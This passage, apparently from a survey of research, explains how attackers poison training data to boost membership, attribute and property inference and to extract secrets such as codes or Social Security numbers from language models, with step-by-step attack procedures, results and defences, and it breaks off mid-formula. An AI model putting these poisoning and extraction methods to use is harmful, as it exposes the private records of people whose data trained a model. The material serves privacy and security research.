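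At a cap of 1, one mislabelled copy still improved the attack a little, but further copies made it less effective than the passive attack at low false-positive rates. For a simple change to training, the cap worked well against this attack, but it did little against passive attacks, which kept a high success rate.

A much tighter cap of 0.001 brought the passive attack close to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, or about 45% more errors. At this setting, poisoning again strengthened the attack, by up to a factor of three at low false-positive rates. Differential privacy, covered in its own section, applies the same idea more strictly and gives a provable privacy guarantee.

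### A replication, and copies that cancel the poison

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-9. They measured success on a scale from 0, where the attacker can only guess, to 1, where members and non-members separate perfectly. For targets that were already fairly vulnerable, eight mislabelled copies raised success from 0.55 to about 0.79.

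Liu and colleagues went on adding copies, up to 256 per target. Their theory predicted that more poison would eventually help the victim, because even the correctly labelled record could no longer move the model. Instead, the gain levelled off at about 0.30, compared with 0.24 for eight copies. The gap between the average scores of members and non-members seemed to shrink after about 32 copies, but the scores also varied less from one network to the next, so the two groups stayed about as easy to tell apart. They treat this explanation as tentative. The result means that an attacker loses little by adding too many copies, at least when the model reveals its confidence.

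Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that adds slightly shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the target, with its correct label, to the training data. When the data was also poisoned, the copies reduced the attack's success to about 0.21, well below the 0.55 for the unpoisoned model. Without poison, they reduced it to 0.11. Correctly labelled copies lower the attack's success for the same reason that they are useless to an attacker.

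As a privacy measure, this has a weakness. It hides whether the exact record was in the training set but still reveals that a very similar one was. If the hospital's data contains eight slightly rotated versions of a patient's scan, an attacker who detects them has learned what they wanted to know. Liu and colleagues present the method as a reason to distrust membership tests as evidence, rather than as a defence, since anyone who can add data can push the result in either direction.

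### An attacker who supplies half the data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has a specific target. Tramèr and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack, which tries to expose everyone else's records at once. It needs far more poisoned data, but some attackers can supply that much. For example, if two hospitals pool their records to train a model, each supplies about half of the data.

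In the experiment, an honest party and a malicious party each contributed 12,500 photographs from CIFAR-10. The malicious party took ordinary photographs and gave them all the same label, chosen at random. If that label is "frog", the combined data contains many horses and ships labelled "frog", which makes each of the honest party's correctly labelled horses and ships a little more of an exception.

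At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 16% of the honest party's records, up from 9% without poison. To find half of them, the attacker had to wrongly flag 3% of non-members with poison, compared with 24% without it. The improvement is much smaller than in the targeted attack, but it applies to the honest party's whole dataset. If one candidate in 100 is a member, poisoning raises the share of flagged candidates who are members from about 48% to 62% at the 0.1% setting.

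The pattern across photographs resembled that of the targeted attack. Poisoning hardly affected the easiest 5%, but for the hardest 5% it raised the true-positive rate 37-fold, from 0.1% to 3.7%. The attacker still misses more than 96% of these members. An ordinary record is therefore much safer from an attacker who poisons in bulk than from one who targets it specifically.

Of the kinds of bulk poison Tramèr and colleagues tried on photographs, realistic photographs with one shared wrong label worked best. They also tried giving each photograph its own random wrong label, shifting every label to the next class, and using unrelated material such as handwritten digits and pure noise. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, random wrong labels worked slightly better for a support vector machine.

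Mild loss clipping had no effect on the untargeted attack, and tight clipping combined with the poison severely reduced the model's accuracy. A defender who adopts clipping because it works against the targeted attack would therefore still be vulnerable to a partner who poisons large amounts of data.

### Joint training under secure multiparty computation

Hospitals or banks that train a model together may not be allowed to show each other their data. Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods for this situation. The parties compute an agreed function of their combined data, and each learns nothing about the others' data beyond what the result implies. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

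In the millionaires' problem, the result reveals exactly one bit of information, so each party knows in advance what they are giving away. When the result is a trained neural network, nobody knows how to calculate how much it reveals. Tramèr and colleagues point out that one party can also increase that amount. A malicious hospital can follow every step of the cryptographic protocol but supply mislabelled data, and receive a model that leaks more about the other hospital's patients. This doesn't break the protocol's guarantee, which is that neither hospital sees the other's records or learns anything beyond what the model implies.

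Designers of these protocols know that the guarantee has limits. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) built *Helen*, a system for training linear models jointly, partly in response to two large North American banks that wanted to detect money laundering across institutions. An organisation's data stays hidden even if all the other participants cheat together, and each participant must commit to its data at the start, so it can't switch data halfway through. But Zheng and colleagues explicitly state that the system does not stop a participant from supplying bad data or anyone from attacking the finished model to recover training data.

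They treat data poisoning and membership inference as two separate problems. An active inference attack combines them, since the attack on the finished model relies on the poisoned data. A group that had judged each risk acceptable on its own would have underestimated the two together. It might have reasoned that poisoning would harm the poisoner's model too, and that passive attacks identify few members of the training set.

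One response is for the parties to check each other's inputs. Zheng and colleagues suggest using range checks, which test whether values lie within set intervals, and using cross-validation (training on some of the data and testing on the rest) to find participants whose data doesn't help. A range check can reject a patient record with an age of −5 or 200. According to *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023), range checks were previously the only technique against malicious inputs in secure joint training. *HOLMES* introduces a way to run statistical tests on a party's hidden data, which can also detect data whose individual values are possible but whose overall distribution is wrong.

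These checks would probably work much better against the untargeted attack than against the targeted one. Mislabelled photographs pass any range check, because their pixels are normal. But a party whose 12,500 photographs are all labelled "frog" would fail the simplest test of how often each label occurs. Random wrong labels might pass that test, but cross-validation should reveal that a model trained on the honest party's data predicts a different label for nearly all of the other party's photographs. Eight mislabelled copies among 12,500 correctly labelled photographs would hardly change any of these statistics. The parties would have to search for repeated photographs to find them. The attacker could respond by adding noise to each copy, but this would weaken the attack.

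Another approach is to change how the parties train. *SafeNet* (2022) extends the formal definition of security in multiparty computation to cover poisoned data, and combines the predictions of several models. If each party's data goes into a separate model, one party's wrong labels cannot turn another party's records into outliers. This should block the attack's mechanism, but *SafeNet* tested poisoning that causes wrong predictions, not leakage, and each model could still leak training data without being poisoned. *UTrace* (2024) provides methods for tracing poisoned data back to its supplier after training. Tracing may deter a known business partner, but someone must first have a reason to investigate, and an attacker who only wants to read the model's confidence need not cause any error that users would notice.

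None of this removes the leakage that occurs when everyone supplies honest data. In the two-party experiment, the passive attack already found 9% of members at the 0.1% setting. Zheng and colleagues suggest addressing this leakage by adding random noise to the model before its release, as in differential privacy.

### Exposing a whole class

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' work wants to find the members of one class, such as everyone in a medical dataset with a certain diagnosis. This goal falls between exposing one record and exposing all of them. The attacker never sees the victim's data but has similar data.

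In the simpler of the two attacks, called dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives a random wrong label to each of their own pictures of the target class. In the main example, the victim had 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, the attacker added 1,000 more, and the target class was aeroplanes. The attacker's test gave each of the model's answers a score, which was higher when the answer was confident and correct, and compared it with a single threshold. Poisoning raised the test's AUC from 0.69 to 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

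A budget of 10% is large for the one class that receives nearly all of it. About 900 of the 1,000 added photographs were mislabelled aeroplanes, and the victim already had only about 1,000 aeroplanes. A tenth of that budget raised the average AUC for one type of network from 0.60 to 0.71. The attacker's pictures also have to resemble the victim's closely. When Chen and colleagues made the poison from photographs of aeroplanes and cats in another standard collection, STL-10, the change in AUC ranged from −0.02 to +0.07.

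Human labellers would reject an aeroplane labelled "cat", so Chen and colleagues devised a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture has a label that looks right. It works against developers who use a pre-trained feature extractor, a network that converts each picture into a list of numbers called features. The developer leaves the extractor unchanged and trains only a small classifier, which takes the features as input rather than the picture.

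Suppose the attacker wants to expose aeroplanes. They take a picture of a ship, *x*, and a picture of an aeroplane, *b*. If *g* is the feature extractor, they search for an altered picture *x*\* that solves

minimise ‖*g*(*x*\*) − *g*(*b*)‖, with no pixel of *x*\* more than 16/255 away from *x*.

The limit allows each colour value to change by about 6% of its full range. The result still looks like a ship to a person, and the label "ship" is correct. But its features in the small classifier are almost those of an aeroplane, so the developer has unknowingly added what is in effect an aeroplane labelled as a ship.

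Chen and colleagues tested both attacks with five feature extractors on five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average AUC over the ten classes was between 0.60 and 0.73 without poisoning, depending on the extractor. The dirty-label attack raised it to between 0.89 and 0.94, and the clean-label attack to between 0.83 and 0.87. Accuracy fell by up to four percentage points. The gains were smaller on microscope images of tissue that may contain cancer, which are closer to the medical cases people worry about. The dirty-label attack raised the AUC on these images from between 0.54 and 0.62 to between 0.62 and 0.74.

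The clean-label attack requires the attacker to know which extractor the developer uses. It also stops working if the developer trains the extractor further on the new pictures, as many do. When ResNet50 was trained this way, the average AUC rose only from 0.584 to 0.592. Further training changes the features, so those of the altered ships no longer resemble those of aeroplanes. The dirty-label attack became more effective after the same training, with an AUC of 0.942.

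The attacks were less effective when few false positives were allowed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 found between 3% and 7% of members and the clean-label attack between 1.4% and 2.7%, compared with 1% for blind guessing. Chen and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 shadow models. The gains in AUC were smaller with this test, for example from 0.58 to 0.69 with dirty labels on ResNet50, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives hardly changed.

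The second result is hard to interpret. With that test, every true-positive rate was below 1%, which is worse than guessing, and even without poison the test had a slightly lower AUC than the supposedly weaker threshold. The test may not have fitted this set-up properly, so the result doesn't show that the attack fails. But there is no good evidence here that poisoning a class lets an attacker identify individual members reliably, as poisoning with eight copies of a chosen photograph does.

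Chen and colleagues tried three countermeasures on CIFAR-10, all of which limit how closely the model fits its training data. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked best. It held the AUC between 0.51 and 0.54 under both attacks but lowered accuracy on clean data by two to five percentage points. Early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out examples no longer improves, left an AUC between 0.56 and 0.62. Training with differential privacy also brought the attacks close to guessing. These results support Chen and colleagues' view that their attack works by forcing the model to overfit. However, the results come from the simple threshold test, and an attacker who knew about the penalty might adjust the poison.

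### When the model returns only a label

The targeted attack on photographs works by shifting the model's confidence, which many deployed models don't reveal. Chaudhari and colleagues first asked what happens if an attacker simply adds the poison from *Truth Serum* to an existing label-only attack.

The best of these earlier attacks measures how much one must alter a picture before the model changes its label. Training tends to push the boundary between labels away from training examples, so needing a large alteration suggests membership. The measurement takes about 2,500 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack finds about 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than guessing, and it finds 0% with the poison added.

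The cause is too much poison, a problem their theory predicts. In the ship example, with 16 copies, even the networks that had trained on the original had at most 28.5% confidence in "ship", so an attacker who sees only labels will most likely get the same wrong label whether or not a network trained on it. For this attacker, the poison has to be just strong enough that a model trained without the target gets it wrong while a model trained with it still gets it right. No single number of copies achieves this for every photograph.

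Chaudhari and colleagues' attack, Chameleon, finds the number for each target before poisoning the victim:

1. Train eight shadow models without the target and average their confidence in its correct label.
2. If the average is above 15%, add one mislabelled copy and train the models again. Repeat until the average drops to 15% or lower, or the number of copies reaches a set limit.
3. Put that many copies into the victim's training data.
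4. After the victim has trained the model, query it on 64 slightly altered versions of the target, such as flipped or shifted ones, and count how many it labels correctly. A high count suggests membership.

The second step needs only models that haven't trained on the target. As the copies accumulate, these models lose confidence faster than models that have trained on it. If the attacker stops as soon as the untrained-on-target models misclassify the target, the other models therefore tend to still classify it correctly. The altered versions in the fourth step substitute for the missing confidence scores, because a model with low confidence in the target's correct label will misclassify many of them, while one with high confidence will classify most of them correctly. The attacker uses shadow models to select versions on which confidence behaves much as it does on the target.

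Chaudhari and colleagues tested Chameleon on 500 targets in each of three image datasets, using a ResNet-18 network. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Pictures | Best earlier label-only attack | Chameleon | Average copies per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 22.8% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 52.5% | 0.6 |

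The largest gain was 17.5-fold, on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Chameleon found between 3.1% and 29.6% of members, while the earlier attacks found less than 0.1%. The models' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Withholding confidence scores still helps the victim a good deal. Chaudhari and colleagues report that an attacker who sees the scores and adds eight copies finds 91.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at the same 1% false-positive rate.

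Some of the improvement over earlier attacks does not come from poisoning. On CIFAR-100, targets received an average of 0.6 poisoned copies, so at least 40% received none. Classifiers with 100 classes misclassify many new photographs even without poisoning, so a correct label was already informative for those targets. The benefit of adapting the number of copies is clearer on CIFAR-10, where Chaudhari and colleagues compared it with fixed numbers. The attack found 22.9% of members with the adaptive method and 8.1% with the best fixed number. The adaptive method and one copy per target had the same AUC, 0.76, so adapting the number mainly helps an attacker who wants few false positives.

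Chameleon also needs more preparation than the attack on confidence scores, where poisoning made shadow models almost unnecessary. With Chameleon, the attacker must train shadow models before poisoning anything, and so must guess what data and what kind of network the victim will use. The number of shadow models doesn't grow with the number of targets, and is at most 112 with the settings in these experiments. Training that many takes little compute for small photographs but could be prohibitive for a large model.

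Chaudhari and colleagues found that VGG-16, which has about 12 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, leaked more under their attack. They suggest that more complex models tend to be more vulnerable, but VGG-16 is tiny by 2026 standards, and large systems differ in more than size. The networks that Tramèr, Chaudhari and their colleagues attacked were trained on at most 50,000 small photographs, 100 times over, which gave a single correctly labelled record many chances to counteract the poison. A model trained only once or twice on each of a billion pictures gives it far fewer. Pre-training may also matter, since Jebreel and colleagues found that it cut the passive attack's success on CIFAR-10 to almost nothing. A pre-trained model might resist poisoning too, or poisoning might undo the protection, as it does for ordinary photographs.

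## Attribute inference experiments, and attacks on dataset statistics

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows that a record is in the training data and tries to learn a missing feature of that record.

### Mislabelling both versions of a record

Suppose a model predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The attacker knows the target's income bracket and every feature except gender. In the passive attack, they query the model on two versions of the record, one with "female" and one with "male". They pick the version with the lower loss, where the model is more confident of the correct income bracket. Tramèr and colleagues started from an attack of this kind that Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues published.

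Correlations in the data can mislead the attack. If most high earners in the data are men, the model may well give a high-earning woman a lower loss when her record lists her as a man, even though it trained on her real record. Tramèr and colleagues corrected for this with shadow models, half of them trained on the female version of the target's record and half on the male version. The attacker subtracts one version's loss from the other's on each shadow model, then runs the likelihood-ratio test on these differences.

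In the poisoned attack, the attacker also adds copies of the target's record with the wrong income bracket, half of them female and half male. The model learns the wrong bracket for both versions, so both have a high loss when labeled with the right one. The target's real record has the right bracket, so training on it lowers the loss, mostly for the version that matches it. Because the poison raises the loss of both versions equally, the one with the lower loss is probably the real record.

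Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Adult, a table of demographic data on 48,842 people. They trained small neural networks on random halves of it, chose 500 targets, and added up to 16 poisoned copies of each. They counted "female" as the positive answer, so a false positive is a man mislabeled as a woman. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the original passive attack found 1% of the women, and the attack with 16 copies found 30%. At the point where each attack found half of the women, the passive attack mislabeled 39% of the men, compared with 1.2% for the attack with poisoning.

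These rates are more useful to an attacker here than in membership inference, because women are not rare. Among 1,000 women and 2,000 men, the passive attacker would correctly identify ten women and mistake two men for women. An attacker who poisons the data would correctly identify 300 women and also mistake two men for women.

The gain was smaller for relationship status (married or not), where the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 4% to 18%. At false-positive rates above 5%, every attack, with or without poisoning, did worse than guessing from correlations in the population.

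The headline figures look better than they should for two reasons. First, the 1% and 4% come from the uncalibrated attack, so the shadow models account for some of the improvement. Second, 16 mislabelled records per target are under 0.1% of the training data, but the experiment attacked all 500 targets together, which took 8,000 mislabelled records, about a third as many as the clean ones. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues checked that attacking fewer targets at once gave similar results, but they report no such check for this table.

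### How much does the model add?

Imputation means guessing a missing value from known ones, and statisticians have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in surveys. An attacker can impute values without access to the model. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of an attack that infers gender from profession with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing private.

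Researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion by choosing too weak a baseline. In 2014, a group reported that a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin leaked patients' attributes. Their attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was. But Francis points out that they also ran the attack on patients outside the training set, and it was only 3% more precise on patients in the training set than on those outside it.

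The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it argued that its 2010 publications let an attacker infer people's race and ethnicity. Francis showed in 2022 that anyone could do better by assuming that every resident of a census block belonged to the block's largest group. In a revised analysis, the Bureau excluded residents who did belong to their block's largest group. This removed most of the apparent leak, but the Bureau could still infer the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision.

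*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares the main passive attacks on machine-learning models with imputation, using 1.7 million census records and records of 925,000 Texas hospital stays. For race in the census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the attack by Mehnaz and colleagues 6%. The best attack reached 83% by multiplying the model's confidence by the imputed probability, and nearly all of its accuracy came from imputation.

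Average accuracy can hide a serious leak about a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker pick the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic from the 10,000 in the hospital training data. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. The attacker could learn the correlations from some complete records of other patients. The table shows what share of the 100 picks were correct.

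| Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | Plus the model's answers | Plus the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with little data gains a lot from the model, mostly by examining its internal workings, while one with plenty of data gains almost nothing. For the last column, Jayaraman and Evans found the ten neurons whose activity best correlated with Hispanic ethnicity and combined their outputs with imputation.

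Even this attack doesn't seem to depend on the patient's record being in the training data. In each run, Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom the attack identified using the model's neurons but imputation missed. After they deleted these patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and 11 other patients were newly exposed. The model had learned how ethnicity relates to other features among Texas patients in general, and an attacker could apply that to anyone.

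Jayaraman and Evans call this distribution inference, as opposed to dataset inference, which exploits the target's own record. Some researchers regard distribution inference as ordinary science rather than a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk when the statistics are already public, but often they are not, and the person is harmed the same way whichever kind of inference is used. The remedy does differ, because withholding one's record protects against dataset inference but not against distribution inference.

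### Which groups are most exposed

Mehnaz and two colleagues answered the criticism in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025). They argue that attacks that look weak across a whole table can be strong against particular groups. They also consider the imputation baseline unrealistic, because an attacker will rarely have thousands of records from the same distribution as the training data.

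They trained models on 19 versions of each of Jayaraman and Evans's tables, varying the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the output. The attacks that query the model became more accurate as the correlation grew stronger, whether positive or negative. Imputation didn't become more accurate, since its data still had the original correlation. In another test, they strengthened the correlation among women and weakened it among men, and the women became more exposed than the men.

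An attacker can look for such groups without any data of their own. If marital status strongly predicts income in one group, switching a record in that group from "single" to "married" will change the model's confidence a lot. The attacker compares this change across groups and focuses on those where it is largest. As a defence, Kabir and colleagues propose balancing the correlations across groups. They report that this evens out the risk without making the model less useful.

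This reply is good on who is at risk, but it only partly answers Jayaraman and Evans. A strong correlation within a group is still a statistic about the group, and group members outside the training set are probably about as exposed. The exception is when the training set's correlations differ from the population's. The model then reveals something about the people in the training set that outside data would not, although the inference still doesn't use any one person's record.

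### What poisoning changes in the dispute

None of the attacks in the exchange between these two groups involves poisoning. The poisoned attack on Adult is different because it is designed to detect the target's own record. The mislabelled copies suppress the model's usual predictions for both versions of the target, and the correct record then shifts the prediction for one of them. If the target had withheld their record, the attacker would have had nothing to detect, so this looks like dataset inference.

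Tramèr and colleagues also used a demanding baseline, an imputation model trained on the entire table apart from the 500 targets, which is far more data than most attackers would have. The original passive attack did worse than this baseline on gender. Their calibrated attack beat it only with four or more poisoned copies per target, so calibration alone was not enough. This suggests that Jayaraman and Evans's conclusion about attackers who can only query a model holds for models trained on unpoisoned data, but that a small amount of poison can overturn it.

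But the evidence is thin. It covers two yes-or-no attributes in one table, with small networks and an attacker who knew every other feature of the target. The attack's usefulness also depends heavily on the attribute. For the relationship attribute, the model's extra information helped only an attacker who wanted to be nearly certain about a few people. An attacker who wanted to identify most of the unmarried people would have done better to ignore the model. Attributes with many possible values, such as a diagnosis, might well be harder to infer, because the attacker would need poison for every value, or at least every plausible one.

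### Poisoning to learn a statistic

In property inference, the attacker wants to learn a statistic of the whole training set rather than a fact about any one record. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) imagine small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company wants to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, since a sudden rise might mean that business is going badly. Nobody labels the emails by tone, and detecting spam doesn't obviously require learning it.

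The attacker has two possible values in mind for the share of records with the property, say 30% and 70%, and wants to know which is right. They can collect similar records with and without the property, and the finished model gives them only labels. The attack goes as follows:

1. Collect records that have the property and give them all the label that is less common among such records. Add them to the training data. (If the property is very common, use records that lack it instead.)
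2. Train a set of models on similar data and look for borderline records, which between 30% and 70% of these models put in the same class. These records, together with the poison, become the queries.
3. Train shadow models, half on data with the lower share and half on data with the higher share, all with the poison added. Record their answers to the queries.
4. Train a simple linear model to tell the two halves apart by their answers.
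5. Query the victim's model and feed its answers to the linear model.

The first step works because the same amount of poison has more effect on a rare group. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the training data, *t* the share of clean records that have the property, and *q* the probability that a particular record with the property has the poisoned label in clean data. Chase and colleagues show that poisoning changes this probability to

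[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)*q*] / [*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)].

In one example, a record has *q* = 37% and poison makes up 10% of the data. If 30% of clean records have the property, the probability of the poisoned label rises to 54%, and an accurate model will switch to that label. If 70% have it, the probability rises only to 46%, and the model keeps the original label. The attacker can therefore tell which share is correct from this one query.

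Their theorem says when this is guaranteed to succeed. It assumes a training method that nearly always produces a model whose error rate is within ε of the lowest possible, on the clean data and on the poisoned mixtures. There must also be enough borderline records. Let *c* = 1 − 2*q*, which is close to zero when the label is uncertain, and let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the lower and higher shares. For some safety margin τ, more than 2ε/τ of all records must have the property and satisfy

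*p* / [*t*₁(1 − *p*)] + 2τ/(1 − *p*) < *c* ≤ *p* / [*t*₀(1 − *p*)] − 2τ/(1 − *p*).

If training fails to produce such an accurate model with probability δ, the attacker wins with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

In the example above, with a margin of 0.02 and a model within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest possible error, the condition requires more than 10% of all records to have both the property and a *q* between about 34% and 40%. Few real datasets are likely to meet it, and it is usually impossible to tell how close a real model is to the lowest possible error. The theorem is more useful for its explanation, which oddly implies that the attack should work better on models that generalise well, whereas overfitting usually makes membership inference easier.

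Chase and colleagues tested the attack on US census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. In every case with 9–10% poisoned data, it distinguished between the two possible shares more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One case tested whether the attack could tell if 5% or 10% of the emails were negative in tone. The table compares results on the census data with an earlier passive attack that needs access to the model's weights. The random feature is a column of made-up values, unrelated to the rest of the data, that Chase and colleagues added.

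| Statistic | Passive, labels only | Passive, full access | Poisoned, labels only | Poison used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: 40% or 60% | 61% | 96% | 99% | 3% |
| Black people: 10% or 25% | 55% | 95% | 97% | 5% |
| Random feature: 5% or 15% | 50% | 52% | 100% | 5% |

The last row is the most surprising. A random feature doesn't help a model make predictions, and the model normally reveals nothing about it, even to someone who can read every weight. The attacker makes the feature predictive by giving the same label to all the poisoned records that have it. How much the model then relies on the feature depends on how common it is in everyone else's data.

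The attacked models were mostly logistic regression models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 records. The attack was somewhat less accurate against deeper networks. With 1,000 training records, it was right every time against a network with one hidden layer but 81% of the time against one with five. When Chase and colleagues trained the deeper network on 10,000 records and used more shadow models, accuracy rose to 92%, as the theory would suggest. Too much poison also weakens this attack, because it leaves little of the clean data's influence to measure.

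### Making the attack cheaper

The attack by Chase and colleagues needs hundreds of shadow models in most cases. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to at most four for each possible share. The attacker sees confidence scores and queries the model on about 1,000 records with the property, so each shadow model supplies about 1,000 scores, enough to estimate their distribution. The attacker fits a normal curve for each possible share, sets a threshold between the curves, and chooses the share according to which side of the threshold most of the victim model's scores fall on.

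A formula predicts how far the scores will move. Among records with the property, let π be the share with its usual label, and let *a* = *p* / [π*t*(1 − *p*)]. If the model's odds on the poisoned label were *o* before poisoning, they become *a* + *o*(1 + *a*). Suppose π is 90% and the model starts out about 5% confident in the poisoned label. If poison makes up 0.4% of the data (*p* = 0.004), that confidence rises to about 34% when 1% of people have the property (*t* = 0.01), but only to about 16% when 3.5% do (*t* = 0.035). With this much poison, Chaudhari and colleagues could tell with 96% accuracy whether women who work in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the Adult table's records.

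In one comparison on a laptop-class chip, SNAP took 13.6 seconds and the older attack took 768 seconds. SNAP also seemed far more accurate. When both attacks saw only labels and had to decide whether 30% or 50% of the people in the census data were women, SNAP was right 98% of the time and the older attack 70%. That 70% is hard to reconcile with the 99% that Chase and colleagues had reported for the older attack on a similar question with less poison. Chaudhari and colleagues had to rebuild the older attack, with its authors' help, because its code wasn't public, and the two papers used different proportions and training sets. SNAP's saving in computation is therefore better established than its gain in accuracy.

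They also tested whether an attacker could tell if a group was present in the training data at all. With eight poisoned records, the attack was over 95% accurate at telling whether 0% or 0.1% of the people in a training set were from Germany. Without poisoning, accuracy was between 29% and 62% for the three groups they tried.

In a third task, the attacker has no candidate shares and estimates the true share by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, starting with a guess of 50%. For construction workers, who made up 3.0% of the census data, the estimate was 32.6% without poison and 3.1% with 1% poison. Larger groups were harder to estimate. Private-sector employees made up 40% of the Adult data, but the estimate stayed at 50% until the poison reached 5%.

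Chaudhari and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries each user can make and filtering out poisoned data, but they leave testing these defences thoroughly to later work. Filtering might catch an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, all with one label, but it would probably miss one who supplies eight records.

### A statistic and a person

Learning that 40% of a bank's customers are women harms none of them directly. The bank may still want to keep the figure private, because a competitor could use it to target advertising. Chaudhari and colleagues also see a benefit, since an outside auditor could check whether a company had trained its model on a fair mix of people. Inferring a dataset's share of women with 98% accuracy is therefore much less of a threat to individual privacy than inferring a person's gender with 98% accuracy.

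The difference shrinks as the group gets smaller. An attacker who learns that a hospital's data includes someone born in Germany has learned a statistic, but if the town has only one such resident, they have also learned that this person was a patient. A statistic about a larger group can also expose people when the attacker already knows who belongs to it. Someone who discovers that most of a clinic's patients have a certain infection, and knows that a neighbour goes there, can guess that the neighbour has it. This is again imputation, but the attacker got the statistic by poisoning the model.

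## Extracting text from language models trained on poisoned data

Unlike membership and attribute inference, extraction aims to recover content the attacker could hardly have guessed, such as a card number or a question another user typed. It also needs a different poisoning method, because a language model learns to predict the next token from unlabeled text, so the attacker has no labels to falsify.

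Four studies published between 2022 and 2026 found ways around this. They differ most in what the attacker must know beforehand, which ranges from the exact words before a secret to only the subject of the training data. All four used open models that the researchers trained further (a later section covers commercial models).

### Knowing the exact words before a secret

Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. They inserted canaries, each consisting of a 125-token passage (about 500 characters) and a random six-digit code. The attacker knows the passage but not the code, and ranks the million possible codes by the model's loss.

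Without poisoning, this reveals little. The average exposure was 3.1 bits, which is less than one digit's worth of information and corresponds to about 117,000 guesses. Training did lower the loss on the right code, but the model still gave codes such as 000000 and 123456 a higher probability. Shadow models correct for this. The attacker trains several models *g* on similar text without the canary, and scores each code *c* after the passage *p* by

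log *f*(*p* + *c*) − average of log *g*(*p* + *c*),

where *f* is the victim's model. A code that every model finds likely gets a low score, and one that only the victim's model finds likely gets a high score. Two shadow models raised the average exposure to 7.1 bits, and a larger number raised it to 7.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then poisoned the data in two ways. In prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the text that comes before the secret. This is plausible because developers often join all of a user's text together for training, so an attacker could send a message to someone who is about to write down a secret. The attacker might also design the template into which people type the secret. Secrets leaked more when they followed computer code, random tokens, or a string of tokens chosen to be as unpredictable as possible. Text in Chinese, Russian and other foreign languages made no difference.

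In suffix poisoning, the attacker knows the passage but can't choose it. The attacker adds copies of the passage, each followed by a string of zeros that acts as a wrong label. The model becomes nearly certain that zeros follow the passage and gives every other code a very low probability, so the one record with the true code has more influence. With 64 copies, the average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits.

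An attacker who used both poisoning and shadow models reached 11.4 bits. Compared with using shadow models alone, adding poison cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230 and raised the share of codes found within 100 guesses from 10% to 42%. For an attacker without shadow models, poisoning raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, almost exactly as much as shadow models did without poison. For a large model, adding some text to the training data is probably much cheaper than training even one shadow model.

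Poisoning increased exposure even when the attacker didn't know the whole passage, as long as they knew more than the last eight tokens (about six English words) before the secret. Knowing more of the passage helped.

The poison in this experiment was easy to spot. The 64 copies for a single secret made up 0.3% of the training text, and they were identical, so a developer who deletes repeated passages would remove nearly all of them. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. The experiment is good evidence that the method works, but we can't infer from it how much a current model would leak.

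### Surrounding a secret with decoys

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) also assumes that the attacker knows the words before the secret. For example, if the training data contains the sentence "SSN number for Alice is 109387344", with a made-up US Social Security number, the attacker adds about 100 decoys, which are copies of the sentence with other numbers.

Tramèr and colleagues raised the probability of one false continuation, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues aim to lower the probability of many. Ordinary training on Alice's record lowers the loss on her real number, while the attacker raises the loss on the decoys. The real number then has a lower loss than the decoys around it, and the model is very likely to produce it after the words "SSN number for Alice is".

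They tested three versions. In the first, the attacker can change the loss function that the victim uses for training:

total loss = (sum of losses on ordinary records) − α × (sum of losses on decoys).

Training minimises the total, so it lowers the loss on ordinary records, including Alice's, and raises the loss on decoys. α sets the weight given to the decoys.

In the second version, the attacker can only add data. This creates a problem, because normal training on a decoy teaches the model the decoy. The attacker gets around it by putting a short string of tokens in front of each decoy. They look for a string that makes a normal training step on the altered decoy push the model away from the plain one. Let *g* be the gradient for the plain decoy, meaning the list of numbers that says how its loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and let *g*ₛ be the gradient for the decoy with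 the string in front. The attacker picks the string that minimises

1 − cos(*g*ₛ, −*g*),

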